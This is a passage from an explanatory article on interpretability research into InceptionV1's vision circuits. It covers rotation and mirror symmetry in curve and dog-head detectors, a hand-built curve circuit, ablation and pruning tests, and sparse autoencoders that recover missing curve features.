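In Olah and colleagues' example, green-purple colour-contrast detectors combine into a neuron that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. At the right-hand edge of the centre, green is on the left and purple is on the right, so a contrast detector for that arrangement should excite the neuron when the detector is active to the right of the centre. To the left of the centre, the same arrangement has purple on the inner side, so the detector should inhibit the neuron there. The kernel therefore has a positive half and a negative half, like the kernels of the high-low frequency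 detectors. For contrast detectors at other orientations, the two halves are rotated to match. A neuron for purple surrounded by green uses the same kernels with the signs reversed.

Oriented edge detectors can also feed neurons that detect patterns with no preferred direction. One such neuron responds to small circles because edges perpendicular to the line from the centre excite it, and another responds to diverging lines because edges parallel to that line excite it. A vertical edge detector that ignores which side is dark is unchanged by a half turn, and so is a circle detector. The rule therefore requires the kernel connecting them to be unchanged by a half turn, so K(−u) = K(u). For example, vertical edges to the left and right of the centre must excite the circle detector equally.

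This does not apply to curve detectors, because a half turn changes a curve into a different one. A curve that bulges upward fits the top of a circle but not the bottom. The kernel from an upward-curve detector to a circle detector should therefore be positive above the centre, and the kernel from a downward-curve detector should be positive below it. InceptionV1 also has "evolute" detectors, which respond when curves face away from the centre, so their kernel from the upward-curve detector should be positive below the centre.

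The pattern recurs at several sizes. Small curves form a small circle detector in mixed3a, medium-sized curves form an evolute detector in mixed3b, and large curves form both circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a. A reader who has understood the arrangement in one layer can recognise it in later ones. Here, however, T moves features from one pair of layers to another, so no single grid of kernels contains all the copies.

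Sometimes a network builds oriented features and uses them almost immediately to make invariant ones. For example, a group of neurons for colour in general and another for black and white combine into detectors with colour on one side and black and white on the other. These detectors then combine into neurons that respond to black and white in the centre and colour around it, or the reverse. For one such neuron, 3b:208, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two steps. The product, which they call expanded weights, showed more plainly how the neuron depends on features two layers back, including that it responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

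Expanded weights can also hide a circuit. A detector for vertical object boundaries ignores which side has the fine texture because it adds the outputs of oppositely oriented high-low frequency detectors. At any given position, a fine-texture neuron two layers back excites one of these detectors and inhibits the other, so its effects nearly cancel when the weights are multiplied out. The neuron still influences the boundary detector because the ReLU between the layers, which the expanded weights leave out, stops a strongly inhibited detector from cancelling an active one.

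### From one equivariant family to another

When both families have orientations or hues, a researcher has to compare each input with each output. Olah and colleagues begin with colour centre-surround neurons in two successive layers. A neuron excites the one with the same hue in the next layer, inhibits those with slightly different hues and has little effect on those with very different hues. In early layers, neurons with very different hues inhibit each other as well. By later layers the network has separated very different hues, and inhibition is mostly between neurons with similar ones.

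Olah and colleagues chose neurons with a simple pattern for this example. Neurons that respond to a range of hues have more complicated weights, but their kernels don't have to be rotated, because changing the hue doesn't move anything in the image.

The kernels in curve circuits also rotate. Early curve detectors in mixed3a connect to the more selective ones in mixed3b through 5×5 grids of weights. When two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights between them form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron sums the early detector's responses to short curves in the right direction at each point along its arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron along the same arc.

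Olah and colleagues observed that, between detectors with similar but unequal orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that better matches the early detector. This makes sense because an arc changes direction along its length, so an early detector tilted slightly clockwise fits one end better and one tilted slightly anticlockwise fits the other.

The circuit that builds line detectors from colour contrast detectors involves two transformations, rotation and change of hue. A change of colour across a line is evidence for the line, so horizontal colour boundaries of every hue excite a horizontal line detector and vertical ones inhibit it. The reverse is true for a vertical line detector. The inputs and outputs are both equivariant to rotation. The inputs are also equivariant to changes of hue, but the outputs are invariant to them because a line detector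 isn't tuned to a particular hue.

All this evidence comes from pictures of the kernels. Olah and colleagues do not report how far each kernel deviates from the rotated version of its neighbour, and they say they picked the curve detectors in their example for clean weights and even spacing. The pictures are convincing evidence that the pattern exists, but weak evidence of how exactly the whole family follows it.

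### How much the rule saves

Olah and colleagues' example has four curve detectors in each layer, each a quarter turn from the next. It is a good example for counting weights because a quarter turn maps the grid exactly onto itself. Connecting four inputs to four outputs takes 16 kernels of 25 weights each, or 400 weights in total.

The rule makes two kernels rotated copies of each other if the angle from the input curve to the output curve is the same for both. That angle can be 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so four kernels determine all 16. The rule doesn't restrict the weights within each of these four kernels, because only a rotation of 0 degrees leaves a curve unchanged. This leaves 4 × 25 = 100 free weights.

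A simple arc is also its own mirror image. Reflecting everything from left to right leaves an input curve that bulges upward unchanged, but turns an output curve at 90 degrees into the one at 270 degrees. The kernels for these two angles must therefore be mirror images, and one set of 25 weights supplies both. Output curves at 0 and 180 degrees stay the same, so each of their kernels must be mirror-symmetric. In such a 5×5 kernel, the two left-hand columns determine the two right-hand ones, which leaves three free columns of five weights, or 15. The total number of free weights is 25 + 15 + 15 = 55.

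| Assumption | Different kernels | Free weights |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 16 | 400 |
| Quarter turns | 4 | 100 |
| Quarter turns and mirror images | 3 | 55 |

The saving has a general limit. Suppose a group has n transformations and a circuit has N weights. Starting from any one weight, the n transformations lead to at most n different weights, all of which must be equal. The rule therefore divides the weights into sets of at most n, with one free value per set, and there must be at least N/n sets:

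free weights ≥ N / n

Quarter turns and reflections together make a group of eight, so the limit here is 400/8 = 50. The actual number is slightly higher because some weights lie on a mirror line. Reflecting across that line leaves them in place, so their sets contain four weights instead of eight.

A mirrored pair can at most halve the number of weights, and twelve rotations can at most reduce it twelvefold. Larger savings require more transformations, as in the circuit from colour contrast to lines. An ideal version of this circuit could have eight hues and four orientations of contrast, with one horizontal and one vertical line detector. Changing a hue to its opposite is equivalent to rotating the contrast detector by half a turn, so there are 16 distinct contrast detectors. Connecting them to the two line detectors takes 32 kernels, or 800 weights if the kernels are 5×5.

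The rule leaves only two kernels, one for colour boundaries that run along the line and one for boundaries that cross it. Rotating any detector in this circuit by a half turn and switching to the opposite hue leaves it unchanged, so each kernel must also be unchanged by a half turn. This means 12 of a kernel's 25 weights are determined by the other 13. The circuit therefore has 26 free weights, close to the limit of 800/32 = 25. The two kernels correspond to the two halves of the verbal description, excitation along the line and inhibition across it.

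These counts assume exact copies and even spacing. The trained network's weights match only approximately, so using 55 numbers instead of the original 400 would produce an idealised circuit. The counts don't measure how well that circuit would work in place of the original.

### Averages over whole layers

Inspecting chosen families of neurons can't show whether the rule affects a layer as a whole. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge et al., 2025) uses a cruder measure that covers every neuron. It averages all the kernels in a layer, position by position, and tests whether the average is symmetric.

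The weight rule predicts that the average of a layer's kernels should stay the same under rotation. If the layer contains the rotated version of each of its kernels, rotating them all only changes their order. Individual kernels can still be strongly directional.

To score a kernel, they first scale it to length 1, where length means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They then apply the seven symmetries of a square other than doing nothing: three rotations and four reflections. The score is

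S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ ‖T(K) − K‖

where the sum runs over the seven transformations and the double bars denote length. Two kernels of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the score lies between 0 and 1, and a kernel that all seven transformations leave unchanged scores 1. A 3×3 kernel with −1 down the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 down the right scores only about 0.31, because just one of the seven, the top-to-bottom reflection, leaves it as it was.

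In networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the average kernels were mostly close to symmetric, except in the first layer. The same network with random weights did not show this, so the symmetry arises in training. A symmetric average can show that a layer has no overall preference for a direction, but it doesn't establish that the layer contains families, because kernels pointing in all directions equally often would also have a symmetric average, even if no two of them were copies. Showing that the weight rule holds requires comparing individual kernels.

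In some layers of ResNet-18 the symmetry dropped sharply, mainly where the convolution moves two cells at a time to produce a coarser grid. Alsallakh and colleagues trace this to the zeros that pad the edges of the layer's input. With a 3×3 kernel, steps of two cells and an input of even width, the kernel reaches the added zeros on the top and left but never on the bottom and right. The layer therefore processes opposite sides differently, and the weights adapt to this difference during training. Several changes reduced the problem, including training on images 225 pixels wide instead of 224.

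The uneven edges also affect the network's behaviour. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained a network that labels each pixel of a photograph, with a different treatment of the edges. The share of pixels that received the same label in a photograph and its mirror image rose from 91.42% to 93.61%, while accuracy hardly changed. The choice of padding can therefore weaken a symmetry that training would otherwise produce.

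### The dog-head circuit

The part of InceptionV1 that recognises dogs' heads has mirror symmetry across several layers. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit with one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. Their diagrams show the circuit's neurons in four successive layers: mixed3b, mixed4a, mixed4b and mixed4c.

The pathways begin with a mirrored pair of neurons in mixed3b. Mixed4a has detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, and mixed4b has detectors for a head with a neck. At each step, a neuron excites its successor in the same pathway and inhibits the corresponding neuron in the other. By mixed4c, the circuit has neurons that respond to a head facing either way, though some neurons in mixed4b already appear to combine the two directions.

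The kernels show that position matters as well as direction. A detector for a head with a neck responds to a head only on the side where it belongs, and for the mirrored detector that is the other side. Writing x for the horizontal offset and y for the vertical one, the rule for two successive neurons in each pathway is

K(left → left′; x, y) ≈ K(right → right′; −x, y)

The same equation holds for the inhibition between the pathways, with left → right′ on one side and right → left′ on the other.

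Where the pathways merge, a left-facing head excites the invariant neuron at positions extending from the centre in one direction, and a right-facing head excites it at positions extending in the opposite direction, so the snout ends up at about the same point in both cases. The two kernels are again mirror images, as the rule requires when reflection leaves the output feature unchanged.

The symmetry roughly halves the work of understanding the circuit. A circuit with one mirrored pair of neurons in each of the first three layers and one invariant neuron in the last has ten kernels, with four in each of the two steps between pairs and two in the final step. Five of them determine the rest. Each of the first two steps needs one kernel within a pathway and one between pathways, and the final step, where the pathways merge, needs only one. The second pathway does the same job as the first,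 so it needs no separate explanation.

Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects each case separately and then combines them into a neuron that responds to any of them. A simpler neuron that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would also ignore the direction of the head, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that training produced the more careful solution. They add that some parts of heads also influence the later detectors without passing through the left and right pathways, so the circuit does not account for the whole response.

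A plain union would behave like the logical operation OR, which is true if at least one of its inputs is true. Mutual inhibition makes the result more like exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one input is true. A toy calculation shows why. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at about the same place, and let each pathway subtract half of the other's activation at every step:

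l′ = ReLU(l − r/2),  r′ = ReLU(r − l/2)

If l = 1 and r = 0, nothing changes, and after two steps the final neuron receives a total of 1. If both are 1, they fall to 0.5 each after one step and to 0.25 each after two, so the final neuron receives only 0.5. Evidence for both directions at once produces a weaker response than evidence for one. In an unclear case such as l = 1 and r = 0.5, the inhibition reduces the weaker pathway to zero after one step and leaves the stronger one at 0.75.

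The circuit only partly resembles XOR. When both directions are present, the final response is reduced but need not be zero, and with weaker inhibition it could exceed the response to one direction alone. The inhibition also acts only within the area the kernels cover, so two dogs facing each other from opposite sides of a photograph could both excite the invariant detector, each at its own position. Reducing the response to both directions makes sense for a single head, which can't face both ways at once.

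This account comes from reading the weights together with feature visualisations. When Olah and colleagues described the circuit, they said they planned to test the account by editing the weights, but they had not yet done so. Distill presented the whole series of articles as early-stage exploratory research.

Unioning over cases also occurs in much simpler circuits, such as the boundary detectors in mixed3b and the conv2d1 edge detectors that combine opposite Gabor filters. Olah and colleagues call such a recurring pattern a circuit motif, and they also count equivariance and superposition as motifs. The term comes from systems biology, where researchers found that the same small patterns of connections recur in the networks through which genes regulate one another. A motif can save researchers work even when the circuits are not copies of each other. No rotation or reflection turns a Gabor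 filter into a dog-head detector, but a researcher who has seen two opposite cases merge in one circuit knows what to look for in the next.

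## Rebuilding the curve circuit from a short description

A few sentences about lines, tangents and rotations might describe a whole circuit or only its most regular part. One way to check is to rebuild the circuit from the description, without the trained weights, and compare the new neurons with the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did this for the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. The detectors' circuit has about 50,000 parameters and runs through the model's first five layers.

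### From edges to curves

The circuit starts with Gabor filters. These feed proto-lines, which are rough forerunners of line detectors, and proto-lines feed both line detectors and early curve detectors. Lines and early curves then feed the curve detectors in mixed3b. At every step, the earlier shape excites the later one along its tangent. (The tangent at a point on a curve is the straight line that touches the curve there and runs in the same direction.)

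For example, a neuron might detect an arc that bulges upward, like the top of a circle. The arc is horizontal at its highest point, so a horizontal line there is evidence for the arc, and the kernel from a horizontal line detector should have its positive weights around that point. Further right the arc slopes downward, so the kernel from a detector for lines with that slope should have its positive weights nearer the right end. The curve neuron adds up the evidence from all these places, and only a complete arc supplies all of it.

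An early curve detector provides more information than a line detector because its response also depends on which way the edge bends. But early detectors also respond weakly to curves half a turn away from the ones they prefer. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) calls these weak responses echoes. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, and the inhibition they receive from oppositely oriented early curve detectors may be why. Suppose an early detector has an activation of 1 for its preferred curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and a later neuron adds the activation of the matching early detector and subtracts half that of the opposing one. For the preferred curve, the later neuron receives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For the opposite curve, it receives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero.

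The first curve detectors appear in conv2d2 and come in two kinds. Some respond most strongly to several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii. The researchers believe these help later detectors respond to curves of many sizes. Others, called combed edges, respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. They also respond to curves, and the network uses them to build later curve detectors.

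### The description

An idealised version of the tangent rule fits in three lines. Let a be an earlier detector, b a later one and u an offset in the kernel between them, and let p and q be positive numbers:

K(a → b; u) = p, if u lies on shape b and a matches the tangent of b there

K(a → b; u) = −q, if u lies on shape b and a has the opposing orientation

K(a → b; u) = 0, otherwise

For connections between early curves and curves, the "opposing orientation" is half a turn away. The weights in real kernels vary more smoothly than this, fading as the match gets worse.

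The same rule for the weights works at every orientation. If shape b turns by some angle, the point u on it moves to Ru, and the tangent there turns by the same angle. A detector that matched the tangent before the rotation still matches it if the detector turns by that angle too. The weights therefore satisfy the rule for an equivariant circuit.

The curve circuit can be described in a few sentences. The network builds proto-lines from Gabor filters, lines and early curves from proto-lines, and curves from lines and early curves. At each step, detectors that match the later shape's tangent excite that shape's detector, and opposing ones inhibit it. Each type of detector comes in copies rotated around the circle.

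That is enough to understand the algorithm, but building working neurons also requires choosing the size of each shape, the number of orientations it comes in, the strengths of excitation and inhibition, and the biases.

### A network written by hand

Olah (2020) presented the rebuilt circuit in a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, several months before the full article appeared. A small Python program set the weights of a neural network without any training, creating hundreds of neurons over five layers. Olah called the result a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for reproducing a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. The researchers also call it an "artificial artificial neural network".

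To test the hand-written circuit, they drew curves with a range of radii and orientations and compared how its neurons and the trained ones responded. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written neurons "approximate the natural ones." *Zoom In*, an earlier paper by Olah and colleagues, uses similar wording and lists the hand-written circuit as one argument that the trained neurons really detect curves.

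The experiment is strong evidence that the tangent rule is enough to detect curves. If the researchers had overlooked an essential step, their network would probably not have worked, since 50,000 arbitrary numbers are unlikely to produce a working network by luck. The experiment is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects curves this way, because two networks can respond similarly to drawn curves for different reasons. The main evidence that InceptionV1 uses the tangent rule is that its trained kernels have positive weights along the tangents.

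"Clean room" also needs some qualification, because Olah, who wrote the artificial network, had begun studying the real neurons and drawing diagrams of their weights in 2018. He didn't copy the weights, but he knew what they looked like. A stricter test would give the written description to someone who had never seen the trained network and have them choose the remaining strengths and sizes.

### What the copy lacked

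The hand-made neurons were not robust to colour and texture, unlike the originals. They could still do well on drawn curves with simple backgrounds, because those images hardly test this robustness.

The difference matters a great deal in photographs. *Curve Detectors* describes finding curves across a wide variety of natural images as a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision, which relied on hand-written rules. The geometry is easier to write down than the rest of the task, because a program also has to recognise the same arc as the rim of a plate, the edge of a shadow or a boundary between two kinds of fur. The trained network handles such cases partly by adding texture and colour detectors to its shape detectors layer by layer, and the short description omits these inputs.

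The short description also leaves out an effect called combing. Curve detectors respond a little more strongly when small lines cross or touch the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The tangent rule doesn't predict this, because a perpendicular line has the wrong direction. The researchers saw combing in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. They also mention weak evidence for it in a macaque monkey. Another team had searched for images that strongly excite a neuron in visual area V4, and one of the most effective was a circular shape with lines protruding from it.

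Why the neurons do this is unclear. Many important curves in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help the network detect fur. Or combing could be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors.

Suppose a curve detector has to ignore repeating textures and respond only to a line that stands out from its surroundings. Parallel lines beside the curve should then reduce its response, but only to a limited extent. The network could do this with an earlier neuron that excites the curve detector and is switched off by parallel lines. Once that neuron is at zero, more parallel lines have no effect, so the reduction can't exceed what the neuron had been contributing. Perpendicular lines that activate the same neuron would excite the curve detector as a side effect.

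If combing rotates with the curve, it adds one sentence to the description rather than ten, because the same rotations generate every copy. Colour and texture need a longer description because they involve many more input neurons, some of which do not belong to evenly spaced families.

### Back into InceptionV1

Testing hand-made curve detectors on drawn curves can show whether they respond to the right shapes, but not whether later layers can use them, as they use the originals, to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. A more demanding test replaces the trained neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-made ones and measures how well the network classifies photographs.

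According to a later account by another researcher, the team inserted the hand-made neurons and mostly recovered the original performance. That account gives no accuracy figure, and the meaning of "mostly" depends on the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network classifies 70% of photographs correctly, and 68% when all its curve detectors are set to zero. The network keeps 97% of its original accuracy without those neurons, so even replacements that did nothing could be said to "mostly" recover it.

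The useful score is the share of the loss that the copy repairs:

R = (A_copy − A_removed) / (A_original − A_removed)

Here A_original is the accuracy of the untouched network, A_removed is the accuracy without the neurons, and A_copy is the accuracy with the replacements. R is 1 if the replacements restore all the lost accuracy and 0 if they restore none. If the replacements in the example raised accuracy from 68% to 69.5%, R would be 1.5/2 = 0.75.

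R can be negative. The later layers were trained with the original detectors, so they depend on the size of the detectors' activations and on when the detectors don't fire. A copy that responds correctly to curves but also fires at random textures could do more harm than removing the neurons. This is a real possibility for the hand-written circuit because it handles colour and texture poorly, and only a measurement on photographs can rule it out.

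### Does symmetry save a factor of fifty?

An early summary of this work stated, without showing a calculation, that equivariance reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about fifty. Symmetry alone can't produce a reduction that large here. A group of n transformations makes at most n weights equal, so ten rotations can reduce 50,000 weights to no fewer than 5,000. Adding mirror images doubles the group to twenty transformations and lowers the limit to 2,500, which is still more than the 1,000 weights a fiftyfold reduction would leave.

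Counting neurons instead of weights does not help, since ten rotations produce at most ten copies of each neuron. Translation does not make up the difference either, since a parameter count normally includes each convolutional kernel only once.

Hue symmetry can only shorten the description of the parts of the circuit that have colour-tuned inputs, and the hand-written copy had little success with colour. Eight hues combined with ten rotations make a group of eighty transformations, which is large enough in principle, but line and curve detectors are hardly sensitive to hue. Changing the hue leaves both detectors in a connection unchanged, so it maps the weight between them to itself instead of to another, equal weight.

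The rest of the saving must come from something other than symmetry, most likely the tangent rule. Symmetry reduces many kernels to one but leaves all 25 weights of a 5×5 kernel free. The tangent rule fills in those weights from the outline of a shape and two strengths. It also applies in several layers, so a reader who learns it for early curves can reuse it for later ones. This repetition across layers is a motif and not part of the rotation group, so the limit of n does not apply to it.

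Fifty is therefore a plausible rough estimate of how much less a person has to learn, if it includes the tangent rule and the description can be approximate. It is too high as a count of weights that rotation makes equal. Even the first interpretation covers only the described part of the circuit. The differences between trained copies, the inputs for colour and texture, and many small weights remain unexplained.

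### Small weights and selected examples

Besides its main connections from lines and early curves, each curve detector has a "long tail" of weaker connections to other features. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what many of these connections do. But they see no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, and they think any other stimulus that activates the neurons must be rare or have a weak effect.

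One way to measure the problem is to compare each trained weight w with the value ŵ that the description predicts, and calculate the unexplained share:

U = Σ (w − ŵ)² / Σ w²

The score is 0 if the description predicts every weight exactly, and 1 if it predicts zero everywhere. The scale of a neuron is partly arbitrary, so a researcher has to bring the neurons to a common scale before computing the score.

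But a low score can be misleading. Suppose a neuron has ten weights of 1, which the description predicts correctly, and 1,000 weights of 0.05, which it treats as zero. The squares of the large weights add up to 10 and those of the small ones to 2.5, so U is 2.5/12.5, or 20%. If all the inputs have an activation of 1, though, the large weights contribute 10 to the neuron's total and the small ones contribute 50. If the small weights had a random mix of positive and negative signs, they would mostly cancel, and their contribution would typically be less than 2. Whether the small contributions add up or cancel depends on which inputs are active together in real photographs, so we can't tell from the size of the weights.

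Readers might also reasonably suspect that the published examples are unusually tidy, because the researchers chose curve detectors with clean weights for some of their diagrams. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lets readers click on any neuron and see its strongest connections to 50 neurons in the previous layer and 50 in the next. It offers this as "an unbiased view of the weights if you're concerned about cherry-picking."

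This view is a good safeguard against overlooking strong connections that contradict the explanation. Mixed3a has 256 channels, so the view covers about a fifth of a mixed3b neuron's inputs. It leaves out the weakest connections, so it does not help with the long tail.

The hand-written network also partly addresses the worry about selection, because a working network needs a value for every weight and bias, while a diagram can leave out an awkward neuron. But its author could space every family evenly and give every kernel a clean shape. Its success therefore shows that a clean circuit can detect curves, but doesn't show how clean the trained circuit is.

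### Removing parts of the network

Ablation means removing part of a network, usually by setting its activations or weights to zero, and observing what changes. It tests what the part does rather than what it looks like. In an example from Olah's talk, removing the dog-head circuit's neuron for a right-facing head with a neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. The account of the circuit predicts this result, but the slides do not give the number of photographs affected or the effect on animals facing left.

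A researcher can also score a description by removing every weight it does not cover. If the neuron still responds as before, the removed weights were unimportant for the images in the test.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) automates a related procedure, which removes connections while trying to preserve one feature's activations on a chosen set of images. The researchers applied it to a neuron in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer that appears to detect concentric circles, and found that it responds to arcs at different rotations using different weights, but to arcs of different sizes at one rotation using the same weights.

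A control experiment on a different neuron, which responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, makes it less likely that the method produces such divisions where none exist. When the researchers split that neuron's images into two random halves, the pruned circuits for the two halves were largely the same.

A pruning score counts every remaining weight, so for the circle detector it counts the connections for each rotation separately. If those connections are rotated copies of one another, as the tangent rule would predict, a symmetric description states them only once. A network can therefore be hard to prune but easy to describe. A circuit with only a few connections can also be hard to describe, if each connection needs its own explanation.

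Tests on isolated circuits may also miss interactions with the rest of the network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracts a separate circuit for each category of object and finds that the overlap between two circuits ranges from under 1% to over 99%. It suggests that the full network needs inhibition to manage competition between interfering pathways. If so, some weights matter only when other pathways are active, and a circuit that lacks them could work well alone but fail inside the full network. A hand-made curve circuit tested only on curves could fail in the same way.

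### The cost of exceptions

A description can always reach perfect accuracy if it is allowed a list of corrections. A fair measure of its length must therefore include them:

total length = length of the rule + length of the exceptions

The circuit of four early and four late curve detectors, each a quarter turn apart, has 400 weights. Exact rotation and reflection symmetry reduces these to 55 free weights. Suppose some weights depart from the symmetry, and correcting each one takes two numbers, one to identify the weight and one to give its value. With k corrections, the description needs 55 + 2k numbers, which is shorter than the full list only if k is at most 172, or 43% of the weights.

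How many weights need correcting depends on the precision required. Trained weights almost never match to the last decimal place, so nearly every weight would need correcting if the values had to be exact, but none might if the neurons only had to respond to roughly the right curves. Any claim that symmetry shortens a circuit by some factor is therefore incomplete unless it also states how much error the shorter version allows, and the fiftyfold figure is given without that information.

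A description's length also depends on how it represents a family. A list of ten detectors has to include ten orientations, and it leaves the orientations in between unexplained. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) represents InceptionV1's curve features with a block, a small group of directions in activation space that a trained program uses together. A single block covers all orientations as one connected region, while each neuron covers only a narrow range.

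Inside the block, the activations contain waves of the form cos(ωθ) and sin(ωθ), where θ is the curve's orientation and ω is a whole number. The wave repeats after a full turn for ω = 1, after 180 degrees for ω = 2, and after 120 degrees for ω = 3. Olah and colleagues had found families of neurons that repeat after 180 degrees, and *Structuring Sparsity* interprets these neurons as reading the ω = 2 wave. A few waves can thus replace a list of separate detectors, but they describe only the features. Rebuilding the circuit still requires the weights that produce those features.

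### Months of work on ten neurons

The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Even with the help of symmetry, that is a lot of work for ten neurons in a network of about 10,000. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that this effort may seem worrying if the goal is to explain whole networks.

The researchers reply that the basics of a family are usually easy to grasp. They say they understood the main function of the curve detectors at first glance, from feature visualisations and photographs, and spent the remaining months on details and on techniques that also work for other neurons. That is a fair answer for anyone who only wants to know roughly what each neuron detects, but a hand-written replacement requires far more than a first glance, and the curve circuit is the main example of one. Symmetry reduces the number of copies to study, but it doesn't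 shorten the study of the first copy, which took most of the months.

Progress on the rest of the network was uneven. In a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in early vision. Rotated families are most common in those early layers, which fits the idea that symmetry makes neurons easier to understand. But early neurons may also be easier to understand because they detect simpler things and have fewer layers beneath them. He also said in the talk that no one fully understood any non-trivial neural network, and asked how anyone would even formalise full understanding.

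## Missing and mixed copies, and tools that find families automatically

The short description of the curve circuit assumes copies of each detector at evenly spaced orientations. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps between orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two very different orientations, help fill these gaps. A neuron-by-neuron description would have to list the gaps and the double curve neurons as exceptions. But neurons may be the wrong things to count, because a detector can exist in a layer without having its own neuron.

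### Three features in two neurons

Polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition geometrically: a network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions don't have to be at right angles. Most features are then combinations of several neurons.

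A toy layer with two neurons and no ReLU can represent three curves this way. Let the curves A, B and C each be a third of a turn from the next, and let them produce these activations:

A = (1, 0),  B = (−0.5, 0.87),  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. A later neuron with weights (1, 0) receives 1 when curve A is present and −0.5 when B or C is, and its ReLU sets negative values to zero. Two more neurons can detect B and C in the same way. But if A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors for A and B each receive 0.5 instead of 1.

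The symmetry in this layer is exact. Rotating the picture by 120 degrees changes curve A into B, B into C and C into A, and rotates the activations by the same angle in their plane. But a researcher who compared the neurons would find no family, because neither neuron is a copy of the other. Across the three curves, the first neuron's values are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second's are 0, 0.87 and −0.87. No rescaling or reordering turns one list into the other.

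The weight rule W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)) also fails for individual neurons, because T turns a neuron into a mixture of neurons instead of another neuron. The rule can still hold between features. The weight from feature A to a later neuron is the sum of the weights from the two neurons, each multiplied by how strongly A activates the neuron it comes from, and these sums can follow the rotation.

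But superposition does restrict a circuit's weights. The activations for A, B and C add up to zero, so their weights to any later neuron must also add up to zero. The weights can be 1, −0.5 and −0.5, for example, but not 1, 0 and 0. A circuit with features in superposition may therefore be unable to have the clean weights of a symmetric description.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody could find such directions by eye in a layer with hundreds of neurons. The most common tool for the job is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Let x be the list of activations at one position of one image. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

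f(x) = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction in the layer, and bₑ and b are constants. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction long. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K most active features for each input, a rule known as TopK.

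In the toy layer, an autoencoder with the right three directions could represent the activations (1, 0) as one unit of A, or as two units of A, one of B and one of C, because B and C together cancel one unit of A. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. In mixed3b, she used a dictionary with eight times as many features as neurons and restricted it to the branch with 5×5 kernels, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favoring those with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones.

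She then tested the features with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the OpenAI researchers had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at the missing orientations, which no single neuron detected. The layer therefore contains information about these orientations, spread over neurons that earlier researchers had not counted as detectors for them.

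A double-curve neuron, number 359 in mixed3b, split mainly into three features. One detected a curve on the left, another a curve on the right, and the third both curves together. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

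A short calculation suggests why. Let n be the direction of the shared neuron, and let l and r be the other activations that accompany left and right curves. Suppose all three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A left curve then produces n + l. A dictionary that has a double-curve feature along n must combine it with another along l, giving a penalty of 2. With a single feature along n + l, the penalty is only the length of that vector, √2 ≈ 1.41. The more weight the penalty has in training, the more training favours separate features for left and right curves.

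The result fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the penalty would favour the split even if later layers used the double curve as a feature in its own right. Tracing the weights from neuron 359 into the next layer would be a more direct test, since neurons that use only one of the two curves should have some way to exclude the other.

The method also separated features outside the curve family. It split a neuron in mixed3b that responds to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. It also split a neuron in conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not categorise, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Mixed neurons like these could make a family look less regular than it is, because each adds a different second feature to what would otherwise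 be a rotated copy.

Gorton calls her paper a very early report. She believes her examples reflect a general trend but says she does not try to show this systematically. She does not count the curve features the autoencoder found or the gaps that remained, and she does not examine whether the weights of the new features follow the rotation rule.

### Group crosscoders

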